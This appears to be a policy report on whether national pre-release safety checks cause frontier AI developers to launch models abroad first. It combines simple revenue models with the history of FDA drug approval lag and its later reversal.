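# How national safety checks before release affect where frontier AI models are first deployed

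## What is a release gate, and what counts as first deployment?

Some governments require artificial intelligence developers to complete safety steps before they release their most capable models. Others only ask, but can impose serious consequences on developers who refuse. A release gate is any safety step that a government requires, or in practice enforces, before a developer may make a model available. Other industries have had such gates for decades. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar regime for AI, notes that American drug companies have had to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to win approval to sell it since 1938, and that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft. A common worry is that a company facing a gate will launch in a more lenient country first, so that people there are the first to try the product and the strict country gets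 it late. Whether AI developers do this is a factual question, but it needs to be stated carefully, because a launch that is late, one that never happens and one that moves to another country can look the same from outside.

### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as drafting text, translating and writing software. *Certified Safe* counted GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as frontier models in 2024, but none of them would qualify now. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition, though the wording adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul also compares a model with the most advanced models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier models by capability and sets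 no threshold for size or computing power.

Lawmakers tend to prefer a numerical threshold, such as the 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training set by California's Senate Bill 53 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that computation is used as a proxy for capabilities because a company can estimate it before training, whereas a model's capabilities often become clear only after training, or even after deployment.

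*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways a finished model can reach people into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, but five forms of release are enough for discussing launch order.

Internal use usually comes first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. One example is engineers writing code with their own company's unreleased model. Trusted access means releasing a model to a vetted group of users before, or instead of, the public. The American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos this way in 2026, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

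A public app, such as ChatGPT, lets ordinary account holders ask a model questions. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to a model, so a retailer can build a customer-service chatbot on a model it does not own. Both normally rely on remote serving, in which the provider runs the model on its own or rented computers and users reach it over the internet. A provider can try to keep out users in a particular country with a country block, which restricts access through technology, accounts or licence terms. One simple method is to refuse to register phone numbers from that country.

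An open-weight release is different in kind because it lets others download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot reverse this step, though it can still open a closed model later.

First deployment is the first time people outside the developer can use a model, and it needs to be defined for a particular place and group of users. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) dates the hosted version of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to 16 July 2026 and its downloadable weights to 27 July. First deployment was therefore on 16 July, to users of the hosted service, but anyone who recorded only the weights would date it to 27 July. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models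 need, so a small hospital might reasonably consider the downloadable version unavailable to it. Commey suggests recording four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and the point at which a given kind of user can run it. For a remotely served model, the place of first deployment is the country where the users are, regardless of where the computers are.

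Internal use, however heavy, does not count as first deployment, but the boundary is not always clear. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) observes that developers often try a model out on crowdworkers and their own staff before the wide launch, which blurs the point where deployment begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in law between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment". It also seems best not to count access by outside safety testers, since they receive the model to examine it. If their access counted, a gate that requires outside testing would itself produce the first deployment, in whichever country the testers were.

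### From disclosure to approval

The lightest gate is disclosure, which requires the developer to publish or hand over safety information, such as its own test results, but not to wait for anyone to read it. Notification also requires the developer to tell the government before a release, which gives officials time to ask questions. Under testing on request, the developer must let officials or outside evaluators examine the model before release if they ask. Approval is the strictest gate. *Certified Safe* defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator explicitly agrees, based on experiments that demonstrate safety.

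Belfield, who uses the phrase "release gate regulation", expects governments to adopt it in stages. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would also run tests, and eventually regulators would decide whether to authorise deployment. A dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, extra safeguards or further training of the model.

A gate's strictness is separate from the delay it causes, so a quick approval could delay a developer less than a slow test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reads the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for outside evaluations of most systemic risks, though a developer can do part of its other preparations during that time. The American drug law of 1938 gave regulators 60 days to refuse a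 drug, and amendments in 1962 raised this to 180.

Whether anyone can stop the release matters more. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that almost every evaluation body there lacks the power to act on its findings. A test by such a body is a gate only if the developer must wait for it before release, or if the government can impose consequences for a bad result in some other way.

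A government could also require a licence to train a model, which *Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes from a licence to deploy one. Because a training licence applies before release, a developer could not avoid it by launching the model abroad and would have to move the training itself.

### Home-country and host-country gates

A home-country gate is set by the country where the developer is based. It can apply to the developer's releases worldwide because that government has power over the company itself. A host-country gate is set by a country where the developer offers the model, and it applies only to supply to that country. For example, an American rule that barred an American developer from releasing a model anywhere until it had been tested would be a home-country gate. If the same developer also had to pass a French test before serving users in France, that would be a host-country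 gate.

Few governments can impose a home-country gate on a frontier model, because American and Chinese developers build most of these models. Schwab and colleagues write that other governments have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax.

If a home-country gate covers every release, a developer gains nothing by launching abroad first unless it moves the company. A narrower rule that covers only supply to the country's own residents leaves the developer free to launch abroad first. Export controls instead restrict what reaches foreigners. GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the trusted-access version of Mythos, and suggests that American security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

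### Delay, lag, non-release and displacement

A gate can delay a model's release everywhere. If a developer has a model ready on 1 March and a home-country gate keeps it off every market until 31 March, all users wait 30 days and the order of countries stays the same. Such a delay is hard to see from outside because companies seldom publish the date a model was ready. A long wait also doesn't prove that a gate existed. Commey notes that the American developer OpenAI released the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing GPT-2, under a staged release that OpenAI itself chose.

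Launch lag is the time between a product's first launch anywhere and its launch in a given country. GovAI found that the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus launched in the EU 71 days after it launched in the United States. Only the app was delayed. The API opened in both places at the same time, so European software developers could use the model from the start.

Non-release means that a model never becomes available in a country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises this risk for the United Kingdom, whose market is small enough that companies might leave it rather than meet requirements they do not already satisfy elsewhere. Any finding of non-release is provisional, because the model may still be released there later, which would make it a case of lag.

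Displacement occurs when a gate changes the country where a model is first deployed. A lag between launches is not enough to establish it. In a hypothetical example, Country A has a gate, Country B has none, and a developer launches in B on day 0 and in A on day 30. Every row of the table is consistent with these dates. The rows differ only in what the developer would have done if A had no gate.

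| Launch days without the gate | What the gate changed | Displacement? |
|---|---|---|
| A on day 0, B on day 20 | A slipped 30 days and B moved up 20 | Yes: B took first place from A |
| A and B both on day 0 | A slipped 30 days | Yes: A lost a shared first place |
| B on day 0, A on day 10 | A slipped 20 days | No: the gate lengthened an existing lag |
| B on day 0, A on day 30 | Nothing | No: the lag has some other cause |

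Let *a* and *b* be the actual launch days in A and B, and *a*\* and *b*\* the days the developer would have launched without the gate. A's lag is *a* − *b*. The gate caused displacement if *a* > *b* and *a*\* ≤ *b*\*, meaning that A came second but would otherwise have been first or level. The gate's effect on the gap between the countries is (*a* − *b*) − (*a*\* − *b*\*), which is 50, 30, 20 and 0 days from the top row of the table to the bottom.

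This makes the displacement category sensitive to small differences in planned launch dates. A gate that delays launch in A by 29 days displaces nothing if the developer already planned to launch in B one day earlier, but even a one-day delay counts as displacement if the developer planned to launch in both on the same day. Where companies launch almost everywhere at once, gates that cause short delays can produce many cases of displacement that hardly matter. It also helps to separate the top two rows when judging harm, because B's residents are the only users for 30 days in both, but only in the top row do they get the model earlier than they would have without A's gate.

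### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe *a*\* and *b*\*, so a claim of displacement rests on a comparison that stands in for the world without the gate. That comparison has to account for the ordinary reasons companies launch in one country before another. Companies can expect more revenue from a large market. Price caps give them less reason to hurry, whatever the country's safety rules. A model that works poorly in the local language may need more work before launch. Companies also often start at home, where they know the customers and the law. If an American developer launches in the United States a month before Europe, that alone is very weak evidence about European gates.

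A developer's stated reasons help explain a delay, but a company that dislikes a rule has an incentive to blame it. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases it found, and calls its attributions tentative. In nine cases, the main cause appeared to be a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product rather than regulation. This is a sensible way to sort cases, but it does not establish what the developer would have done without the rule. The study also compares Europe with the United States, so its figures would not show the effect of a gate that delayed release equally in both.

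A stronger study would follow the same developers in the same countries before and after a gate takes effect, alongside similar products that the gate does not cover. A threshold like California's 10²⁶ operations could in principle allow this comparison, because models just above and just below it have the same customers, prices and languages, and come from the same head offices. If only the models above the threshold began to appear abroad first, the gate would be the likely cause. The test would still be imperfect, since developers can choose to train a model that stays under the threshold, and there may be too few frontier models near it to compare.

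Comparisons within a single model can also rule out some explanations. Anthropic's location and the size of the European market were the same for the Claude 3 Opus app and API, so neither can by itself explain why only the app was late. The cause must have affected the app differently from the API. It could have been a rule on consumer services or a shortage of the computing power needed to serve a popular app.

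The strongest evidence of displacement would be a developer launching a model abroad first even though its home country, which has the gate, is the larger market and uses the language the model handles best. Displacement would be hard to deny if the same developer had launched at home first until the gate was introduced, and still did so with products the gate doesn't cover.

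## Why would one country's gate change the launch order?

Suppose a developer wants to launch a finished frontier model everywhere on the same day, but one large country requires a 30-day safety review first. The rule is a host-country gate, so the developer can still launch on time in every other country. It can delay the launch everywhere until the review ends, launch elsewhere first and add the gated country later, skip the gated country, or offer people there a reduced product that the gate doesn't cover, such as a version without the capability that triggers the review. If it delays the launch everywhere, all the countries still get the model at the same time. The other three options give people elsewhere the full model first, which is displacement, because the gated country would otherwise have received it on the same day.

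### What each option costs

Let *g* be the model's daily revenue in the gated country and *e* its daily revenue everywhere else. The review takes *R* days. The model stays at the frontier for *T* days after it is ready, and then customers switch to a better one. Complying with the gate costs *C*, including tests, paperwork and staff. Separating the markets costs *S*, including the work of locating users and blocking those in the gated country, and the revenue lost from international customers who want the model in all their offices at once. For simplicity, assume that revenue falls to zero after day *T* and that the review can't start until the model is ready.

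In this invented example, the model earns $10 million a day in the gated country and $30 million a day elsewhere, the review takes 30 days, and the model stays at the frontier for 49 days. Without the gate, it would earn $1.96 billion over those 49 days.

| Option | Earnings | With the invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everywhere | (*T* − *R*)(*g* + *e*) − *C* | $760M − *C* |
| Launch elsewhere first | *Te* + (*T* − *R*)*g* − *S* − *C* | $1,660M − *S* − *C* |
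| Skip the gated country | *Te* − *S* | $1,470M − *S* |

Holding everywhere costs the developer 30 days of worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion. Launching elsewhere first costs it 30 days of revenue in the gated country alone, or $300 million, plus the cost of separating the markets. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to $900 million for that separation. In general, launching elsewhere first costs less than holding everywhere if *S* < *Re*, where *S* is the cost of separation, *R* is the number of review days and *e* is the daily revenue outside the gated country.

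After the review, the model has 19 days left at the frontier, which are worth $190 million in the gated country. If compliance costs more than that, the developer does better to skip the country. In general, this is true when *C* > (*T* − *R*)*g*, where *C* is the cost of compliance, *T* − *R* is the number of days left at the frontier after the review, and *g* is the value of each of those days in the gated country.

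When separation is expensive, holding the launch everywhere can be the best choice. For example, if separation costs $1 billion and compliance costs $50 million, the developer earns $710 million by holding everywhere, $610 million by launching elsewhere first and $470 million by skipping.

Selling a reduced version in the gated country makes the developer less likely to ever release the full model there. Suppose the reduced version earns $4 million a day and costs almost nothing to make. Upgrading to the full model after the review then adds $6 million a day for 19 days, so the developer will upgrade only if compliance costs less than $114 million. Without the reduced version, the limit would be $190 million.

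These amounts are probably too high for a real developer of the same size. Many customers would keep paying for the previous model during the review, so the revenue at stake is only what the new model adds. If three quarters of the $30 million would come in anyway, separation is worth at most $225 million. Starting the review before the model is ready also lowers the amounts. If 20 of the 30 days overlap with other preparations, the gate delays the launch by only 10 days. But the formula leaves out the revenue lost from any customers who switch to a rival during the wait and never return.

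### How long a model stays at the frontier

The 49-day figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score. Epoch reported in July 2026 that 17 models had led the index since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

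A lead as long as GPT-4's would leave 322 days after the review, worth $3.22 billion in the gated country, so hardly any developer would skip releasing there. A seven-week lead would leave $190 million. But the most the developer would pay to launch elsewhere first is $900 million in both cases, because that amount doesn't depend on the length of the lead, *T*, as long as the review is shorter than the lead. Faster competition therefore makes non-release more likely, but has much less effect on whether a developer launches elsewhere first.

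A model probably keeps its customers for longer than seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts a developer's own next model, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced o3-pro after 58 days. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on the finding, adds that the jumps between leaders have become smaller, which gives customers less reason to switch. If the model in the example earned half its usual revenue for another 100 days, the developer could still earn $690 million in the gated country after the review.

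The effect also depends on whether rivals face the same gate. If the next leading model is ready on day 49 but must also wait 30 days, it reaches the gated country on day 79. The first model is then the best one available there for 49 days, worth $490 million, so the review delays its lead without shortening it. The $190 million figure applies if some rivals avoid the gate, perhaps because their models fall below a size threshold.

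### Home-country gates and moving the company

If the home country's gate applies worldwide, the developer can't launch abroad first, even if separating the markets would cost little. Unless it cancels the model or offers a reduced version that the gate doesn't cover, it must delay the launch everywhere and lose $1.2 billion. The gate therefore delays the developer's own launches without moving any of them to another country. Foreign rivals can still launch during the 30-day delay, so people abroad may get a comparable model from another company first.

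If the developer moved to another country, its old home would still be a market, and the government there could still require a review before the model reached residents. The move would turn a home-country gate into a host-country gate, which saves at most $900 million per release, minus the cost of separating the markets.

With four releases a year, the saving in the example could still reach $3.6 billion annually, so a company might move. But moving only the launch is easier, because it requires just a new date and some changes to accounts and access, and the developer can reverse the decision for its next model. To relocate, a company would have to persuade researchers to emigrate, find computing power in the new country and renegotiate contracts. It would then lose the benefit if the old country dropped its gate or the new one introduced one. A government that can stop a release abroad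 can probably also obstruct the export of the model's weights.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected that manufacturers that use AI would find it very costly to move their operations out of the EU to avoid its rules. They thought the rules were more likely to affect where companies built new factories. AI developers might similarly keep their headquarters where they are and open their next laboratory abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected research to leave the EU, however, if its rules covered research and development whether or not the product was deployed. Requiring a licence to train models could also push research abroad.

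### Regulatory competition

Two established views of what happens when countries regulate the same industry differently seem to predict opposite outcomes. In the first, regulatory competition, companies favour countries with lighter rules, and governments loosen theirs to attract or keep business. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments compete with one another through AI, privacy and intellectual property rules, while companies act strategically and sometimes try to capture regulators.

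*AI regulation* describes this as a sequence of moves. A government imposes a rule, and companies either adapt their products or try to evade the rule by exploiting differences between countries' laws, which is called regulatory arbitrage. The government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rule across borders. Outcomes include compliance, successful evasion and companies leaving the country. Launching elsewhere first is a mild form of arbitrage, because the developer still obeys the gated country's law. An article on ProMarket adds that companies are more likely to adapt when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they fear that the government will tighten its rules later. That fear could lead a developer to delay its launch everywhere, even if the $900 million calculation favours launching abroad first.

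Companies also cite the prospect of regulatory arbitrage to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, reports OpenAI's warning that arbitrage would drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. OpenAI has an obvious interest in governments believing this. The warning is about where companies develop models, and a gate could change the launch order without affecting that.

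Governments have less reason to compete for launches than for headquarters. If a developer serves a model over the internet, the country that gets it first gains a few weeks of early access but few jobs and little tax revenue, while a headquarters brings much more of both. Pressure to relax a safety check should therefore come mostly from businesses and residents in the country that imposes it, who can see foreigners using a model they can't.

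Two recent formal models cover parts of this problem, but neither includes launch dates. *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026) is about climate policy. Regional or global regulators first set emission charges, and companies operating in several markets then respond by passing on costs or shifting capacity to places where the rules are less restrictive. Regional regulators anticipate this response when they set their charges, and a government designing a release gate could likewise anticipate how AI companies would respond. In the worked example, each day the government cuts from the review reduces the gain from launching elsewhere first by $30 million.

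*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety investments for two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it to a specialised use. It proves that regulation can make the technology less safe, although well-targeted minimums can improve safety and benefit both companies. The paper models only one regulator, so neither company has the option of launching in a more lenient country.

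### The Brussels effect

The second view is the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to make a compliant product. If making a second version for other countries costs more than it earns, the company sells the compliant one everywhere. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Bradford demonstrates the effect in fields including competition policy, environmental standards and data protection.

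Siegmann and Anderljung applied the argument to the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. In their decision tree, a company first chooses whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell one product or two. They thought the EU market was large enough to keep most big companies, and estimated its share of the world AI market at 15% or more, with some methods giving 20% to 22%. At 15% to 22% of the example's $40 million a day, the EU would bring in $6 million to $8.8 million a day, and a developer could still earn $114 million to $167 million there after a 30-day review. If complying would cost more than that, the developer would skip the EU for that model.

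Whether a developer sells one product or two depends largely on how early in development the versions have to split. If a rule requires different training data, the developer may need to train a second model, and it is often cheaper to sell the compliant model everywhere. If a rule only requires telling users that they are talking to a machine, the developer can show that notice to Europeans alone. Siegmann and Anderljung note that Tesla used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. They expected the AI Act to have a Brussels effect for only some products and requirements. Engler, who predicted a limited effect in an analysis for Brookings, still expected platforms such as LinkedIn to keep a single product.

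The Brussels effect can also work through lobbying. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a global company complies with the strictest rules and then lobbies other governments to adopt them, because the cost of compliance becomes a barrier to its competitors. The evidence for this effect is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung write that the effect is common with American and Californian rules, but that researchers have demonstrated it for only one EU scheme, for environmental management.

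### When each prediction should hold

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the Brussels effect concerns what a company sells, not when. A developer can build one model that meets the gated country's standards, then launch it elsewhere on day 0 and in the gated country on day 30. That country's rules have then shaped the product worldwide, though its own residents get it last. Siegmann and Anderljung's decision tree doesn't cover timing, but they say that developers might respond to the AI Act by launching in other markets first.

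This combination seems the most likely result when a host-country gate mainly requires waiting. A developer can launch the same model on different dates in different countries if it can tell where users are. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, since checking IP addresses or using a European app store might be enough to satisfy the law. The actual cost and effectiveness of such blocks are a separate question, but they seem unlikely to cost close to $900 million.

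Delaying the launch everywhere makes more sense when the review is very short. In the example, launching elsewhere first is worth at most $60 million if the review takes two days. A developer might give that up to have a single launch date and avoid annoying a government it will deal with again. It may also want to avoid looking like it is testing a model on foreigners. Siegmann and Anderljung note that Nestlé drew criticism for making more hazardous products in some developing countries.

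A developer may also delay its launch everywhere if it expects the review to require changes. If it has already launched abroad when officials demand further training, it will have two versions of the model to manage. This may cause little trouble if it serves the model remotely, because it can replace the old version everywhere at once. But open weights can't be recalled, so a developer planning to release them has a stronger reason to wait for the review, if it cares about the result.

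A large market does much more to keep a country from being skipped than to keep it from getting the model second. Suppose a developer earns $30 million a day in the gated country and $10 million a day in the rest of the world. The revenue left in the gated country after the review rises to $570 million, which makes skipping it much less attractive. But launching elsewhere first still pays if separating the launches costs less than $300 million. If a small country instead accounts for $1 million of the $40 million in daily revenue, only $19 million remains there after the review, and a fairly modest compliance cost is enough to keep the model out.

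The lifetime of the product also matters. A medicine can sell for years, so a review of a few months leaves most of its revenue intact and gives the company little reason to skip a large market. The company may still launch elsewhere first, because it can earn revenue there during the review, however long the medicine stays on sale.

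## Did strict drug approval send new medicines abroad first?

Companies have good commercial reasons to launch new medicines in the United States first, because it is a huge market without price controls. But in the 1970s and 1980s they mostly launched in Europe first, and Americans often waited years. Critics called this delay the drug lag and blamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it in the US. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA a way to pay for faster reviews, and over the next decade companies launched slightly more drugs first in the US than in the whole EU. Medicines are an unusually good test of whether safety checks send launches abroad, because the US made approval stricter and later faster while remaining an attractive market.

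### What the 1962 amendments added

Congress tightened drug approval rules in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for sale. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented a similar disaster. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, published their critical history.

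*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) describes how the amendments changed drug approval. Under the old law, the FDA could keep a drug off the market only by ruling, within a fixed period, that the company had not shown it to be safe. The amendments also required proof of efficacy, meaning evidence that the drug does what its maker claims. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had missed its deadline, so in practice a review could last as long as officials wanted. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop them.

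Britain also reviewed drugs before sale, but less strictly. Until September 1971 companies submitted drugs to a safety committee voluntarily, though nearly all did so. The committee would object to a useless drug that carried any risk, but otherwise left doctors and medical journals to judge efficacy. Comparing the two countries therefore means comparing strict review with lighter review, which is closer to the choice most governments face than a comparison with no review.

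### Britain and the United States after 1962

Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) compared when new drugs went on sale in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. The updated figures in his book with Lasagna cover 180 drugs in nine areas of treatment. Of the 82 drugs that reached both countries, 43 came to Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 came to the US first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year.

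By the end of 1971, the remaining 98 drugs had reached only one of the two countries, 77 in Britain and 21 in the US. Some later reached the other country. Cromolyn sodium, an asthma drug, went on sale in Britain in 1968 and in the US in 1973.

Launch dates alone understate the American delay, because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Propranolol, a heart drug, reached the US three years after it reached Britain, but at first only for relatively minor uses. The FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973, and by 1975 still had not approved it for high blood pressure. American doctors could prescribe it for these conditions anyway, but doing so could weaken their defence if a patient sued.

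The main weakness of Wardell's comparison is that it includes no launches from before 1962, so Britain might always have been ahead. British companies might also have preferred to start at home, as Fisons did with cromolyn. But that would not explain why the US was the 56th country to get cromolyn, or the 51st to get rifampin, an important tuberculosis drug. These rankings are more persuasive than the British lead, although some of the countries ahead of the US may have reviewed new drugs lightly or not at all.

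The lag also varied widely by type of drug. Britain was far ahead in heart, respiratory and stomach medicines, but each country had a similar number of cancer drugs that the other lacked. The same law covered all these types, so how the FDA applied it to each one probably mattered too.

### Fewer drugs as well as later ones

Peltzman compared the US with its own past by counting new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the US from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

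To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year and *N* is the number that companies had already introduced. *X* is the size of the prescription market and *P* is spending on doctors, both as logarithms of averages centred two years earlier. The estimate of *k*, a constant, was about 0.67, meaning that each year companies closed roughly two thirds of the gap between the range of drugs they wanted to sell and the range they had. When Peltzman entered the market figures for the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

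An equation fitted to 15 annual observations is weak evidence for that conclusion. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, and the estimate relies on the equation's prediction that they would have recovered without the amendments. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law. The FDA attributed the decline to the industry running out of research opportunities.

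Peltzman's comparison of the US with Britain, based on Wardell's data, is more convincing because both of those explanations should apply to Britain as well. The US introduced 13% more new chemical entities than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971. The two-year baseline is short, but such a large change makes a long-standing British advantage an unlikely explanation.

However, not all of the American shortfall was displacement. Most new British drugs came from companies that also sold heavily in the US. Peltzman thought these companies sometimes abandoned a drug because testing it to American standards would cost too much, in which case Britain never got it either. A strict approval requirement in a very large market can therefore keep a product from reaching any market, which a comparison of launch dates will miss.

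Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases, because consumers lost more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He left drug safety to a separate study. Seidman, a political scientist, reported that policy specialists gave such assessments an "exceedingly chilly reception".

The lag continued for decades. *The drug lag* (Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues, 1989) found that from 1977 to 1987 Britain was first to introduce 114 drugs and the US 41. The lag was no shorter in the second half of that period than in the preceding five years.

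### User fees and review deadlines

*PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson 2009) reports that by the early 1990s the FDA took an average of about 31 months to review a new drug. AIDS activists had pushed the agency into approving AIDS drugs faster, and other patients and the industry wanted the same. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let the FDA charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more staff. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and had risen to $573,500 by 2004.

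In return, the FDA promised to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve months, a limit it later cut to ten. The programme expired every five years unless Congress renewed it, so the agency had a strong reason to meet its targets.

The FDA could meet these deadlines without approving a drug, by sending the company a list of problems to fix. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) found that in the programme's first five years, the FDA approved only 14% of standard drugs within twelve months and only 22% of priority drugs within six. A government could similarly promise AI developers a quick response without giving them a predictable release date.

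Approval times did fall sharply, from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, according to a study of 662 approvals by Berndt and colleagues. They had already been falling by 1.7% a year, and at that rate would have reached 20.4 months by 2002. That leaves about six months of the ten-month drop to credit to user fees and deadlines, with most of that gain coming in the first five years.

Over the same period, launches shifted from Europe to the US. According to counts cited by Olson, the number of drugs launched in the US before anywhere else rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the EU fell from 260 to 151. The combined total barely changed, from 304 to 307. In the 1990s Europe set up a central approval procedure with its own targets for timely review, so it had not simply become more restrictive.

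Olson estimated how much of the shift came from the FDA's reforms, using drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. She found that shorter reviews raised the likelihood of a first launch in the US by 14%. Other changes that she links to the reforms, such as quicker development and better odds of approval, raised it by 31% at the end of the first five-year programme and 27% at the end of the second. The second programme gave companies scheduled meetings with the FDA and, in some cases, let them prove efficacy with one clinical trial.

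By these estimates, the wait for a decision mattered only about half as much as the rest of the route to market. The larger estimates are less certain because the effects of the reforms are hard to separate from those of other changes in the industry during those years.

### The lag moves to Europe and Canada

By the 2000s the FDA was reviewing new drugs faster than its main counterparts. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Aminawung and colleagues, 2012) compared it with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes Downing as saying that 64% of the drugs approved in both the US and Europe came to American patients first. For drugs approved in both the US and Canada, the figure was 86%.

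The FDA was faster even though more of its successful applications needed more than one round of review. MM+M (2012), a trade magazine, reports that the FDA approved only 62% of them in a single round, compared with 96% at the EMA.

Later comparisons of narrower groups of drugs show a larger gap in speed. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings* covers cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019, and *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between June 2020 and May 2023.

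| Drugs | FDA median review | EMA median review |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 2001–2010 | 322 days | 366 days |
| Cancer drugs, 2010–2019 | 200 days | 426 days |
| Rare-disease drugs, 2020–2023 | 244 days | 353 days |

The last European figure is too low for a strict comparison because it stops at the opinion of the EMA's expert committee. The European Commission still has to authorise the drug, a step that took a median of 62 more days for the cancer drugs.

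*Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* is the most useful of these studies for explaining the launch order, because it records when companies applied as well as when they got approval. A drug's lag in Europe equals the delay in applying there plus the extra time the European review takes. Companies applied to the FDA first for 64 of the 89 drugs studied, but across all 89 the FDA application came a median of only 20 days earlier. The European review took an average of 208 days longer. All but four of the drugs reached the US first.

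For most cancer drugs, companies tried to enter both markets at nearly the same time, and patients waited longer where the review was slower. But the FDA had approved twelve drugs before the companies applied in Europe. European reviewers can't have caused that part of the lag, though the prospect of a long review may have made companies less eager to apply.

*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* also found a modest European delay for 2013 to 2023, a reversal of the earlier lag in the United States.

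### Prices, patents and market size

A company may delay launching a drug in a country whose government will pay only a low price, particularly if other governments then ask for the same price. This could plausibly explain late launches in Europe or Canada. It can't explain why drugs reached the US late before 1992, because the US was the large market without price controls, and its prices should have attracted early launches. Strict approval is a much better explanation for that delay.

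High American prices and faster American reviews both favoured launching in the US first after 1992, so their effects are harder to separate in that period. But the US already had a large market and unregulated prices in the 1980s, when companies still launched abroad, so those advantages alone can't explain the shift to launching there first. They may still have led companies to choose the US once its reviews were faster.

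In Canada, price negotiations can add months to the wait for patients who depend on public drug plans. *An international comparative analysis of public reimbursement of orphan drugs* found that Health Canada approved rare-disease drugs a median of 11.0 months after the FDA. Reaching a price agreement with the public plans then took a median of another 14.8 months, including an assessment of the drug's benefits and cost. The stage from the assessors' recommendation to the price agreement took a median of 9.9 or 8.2 months, depending on which of two Canadian bodies made the recommendation. That was somewhat shorter than the gap between the two approvals.

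Companies never submit many of these drugs to the Canadian regulator. According to *Orphan Drug Approval in Canada, 1999-2022*, companies submitted 27 drugs for rare diseases to the FDA in 2020, but had submitted only 14 of them to Health Canada by the end of 2024. Slow review can't have directly delayed the other 13, because Health Canada had no applications to review. Because Canada has a fairly small population and few patients for each drug, the cost of a separate application may be enough to deter companies. Canada matched 83.3% of American rare-disease approvals from 1999–2003 but 60.0% of those from 2019–2022, although the later figure may rise as more applications arrive.

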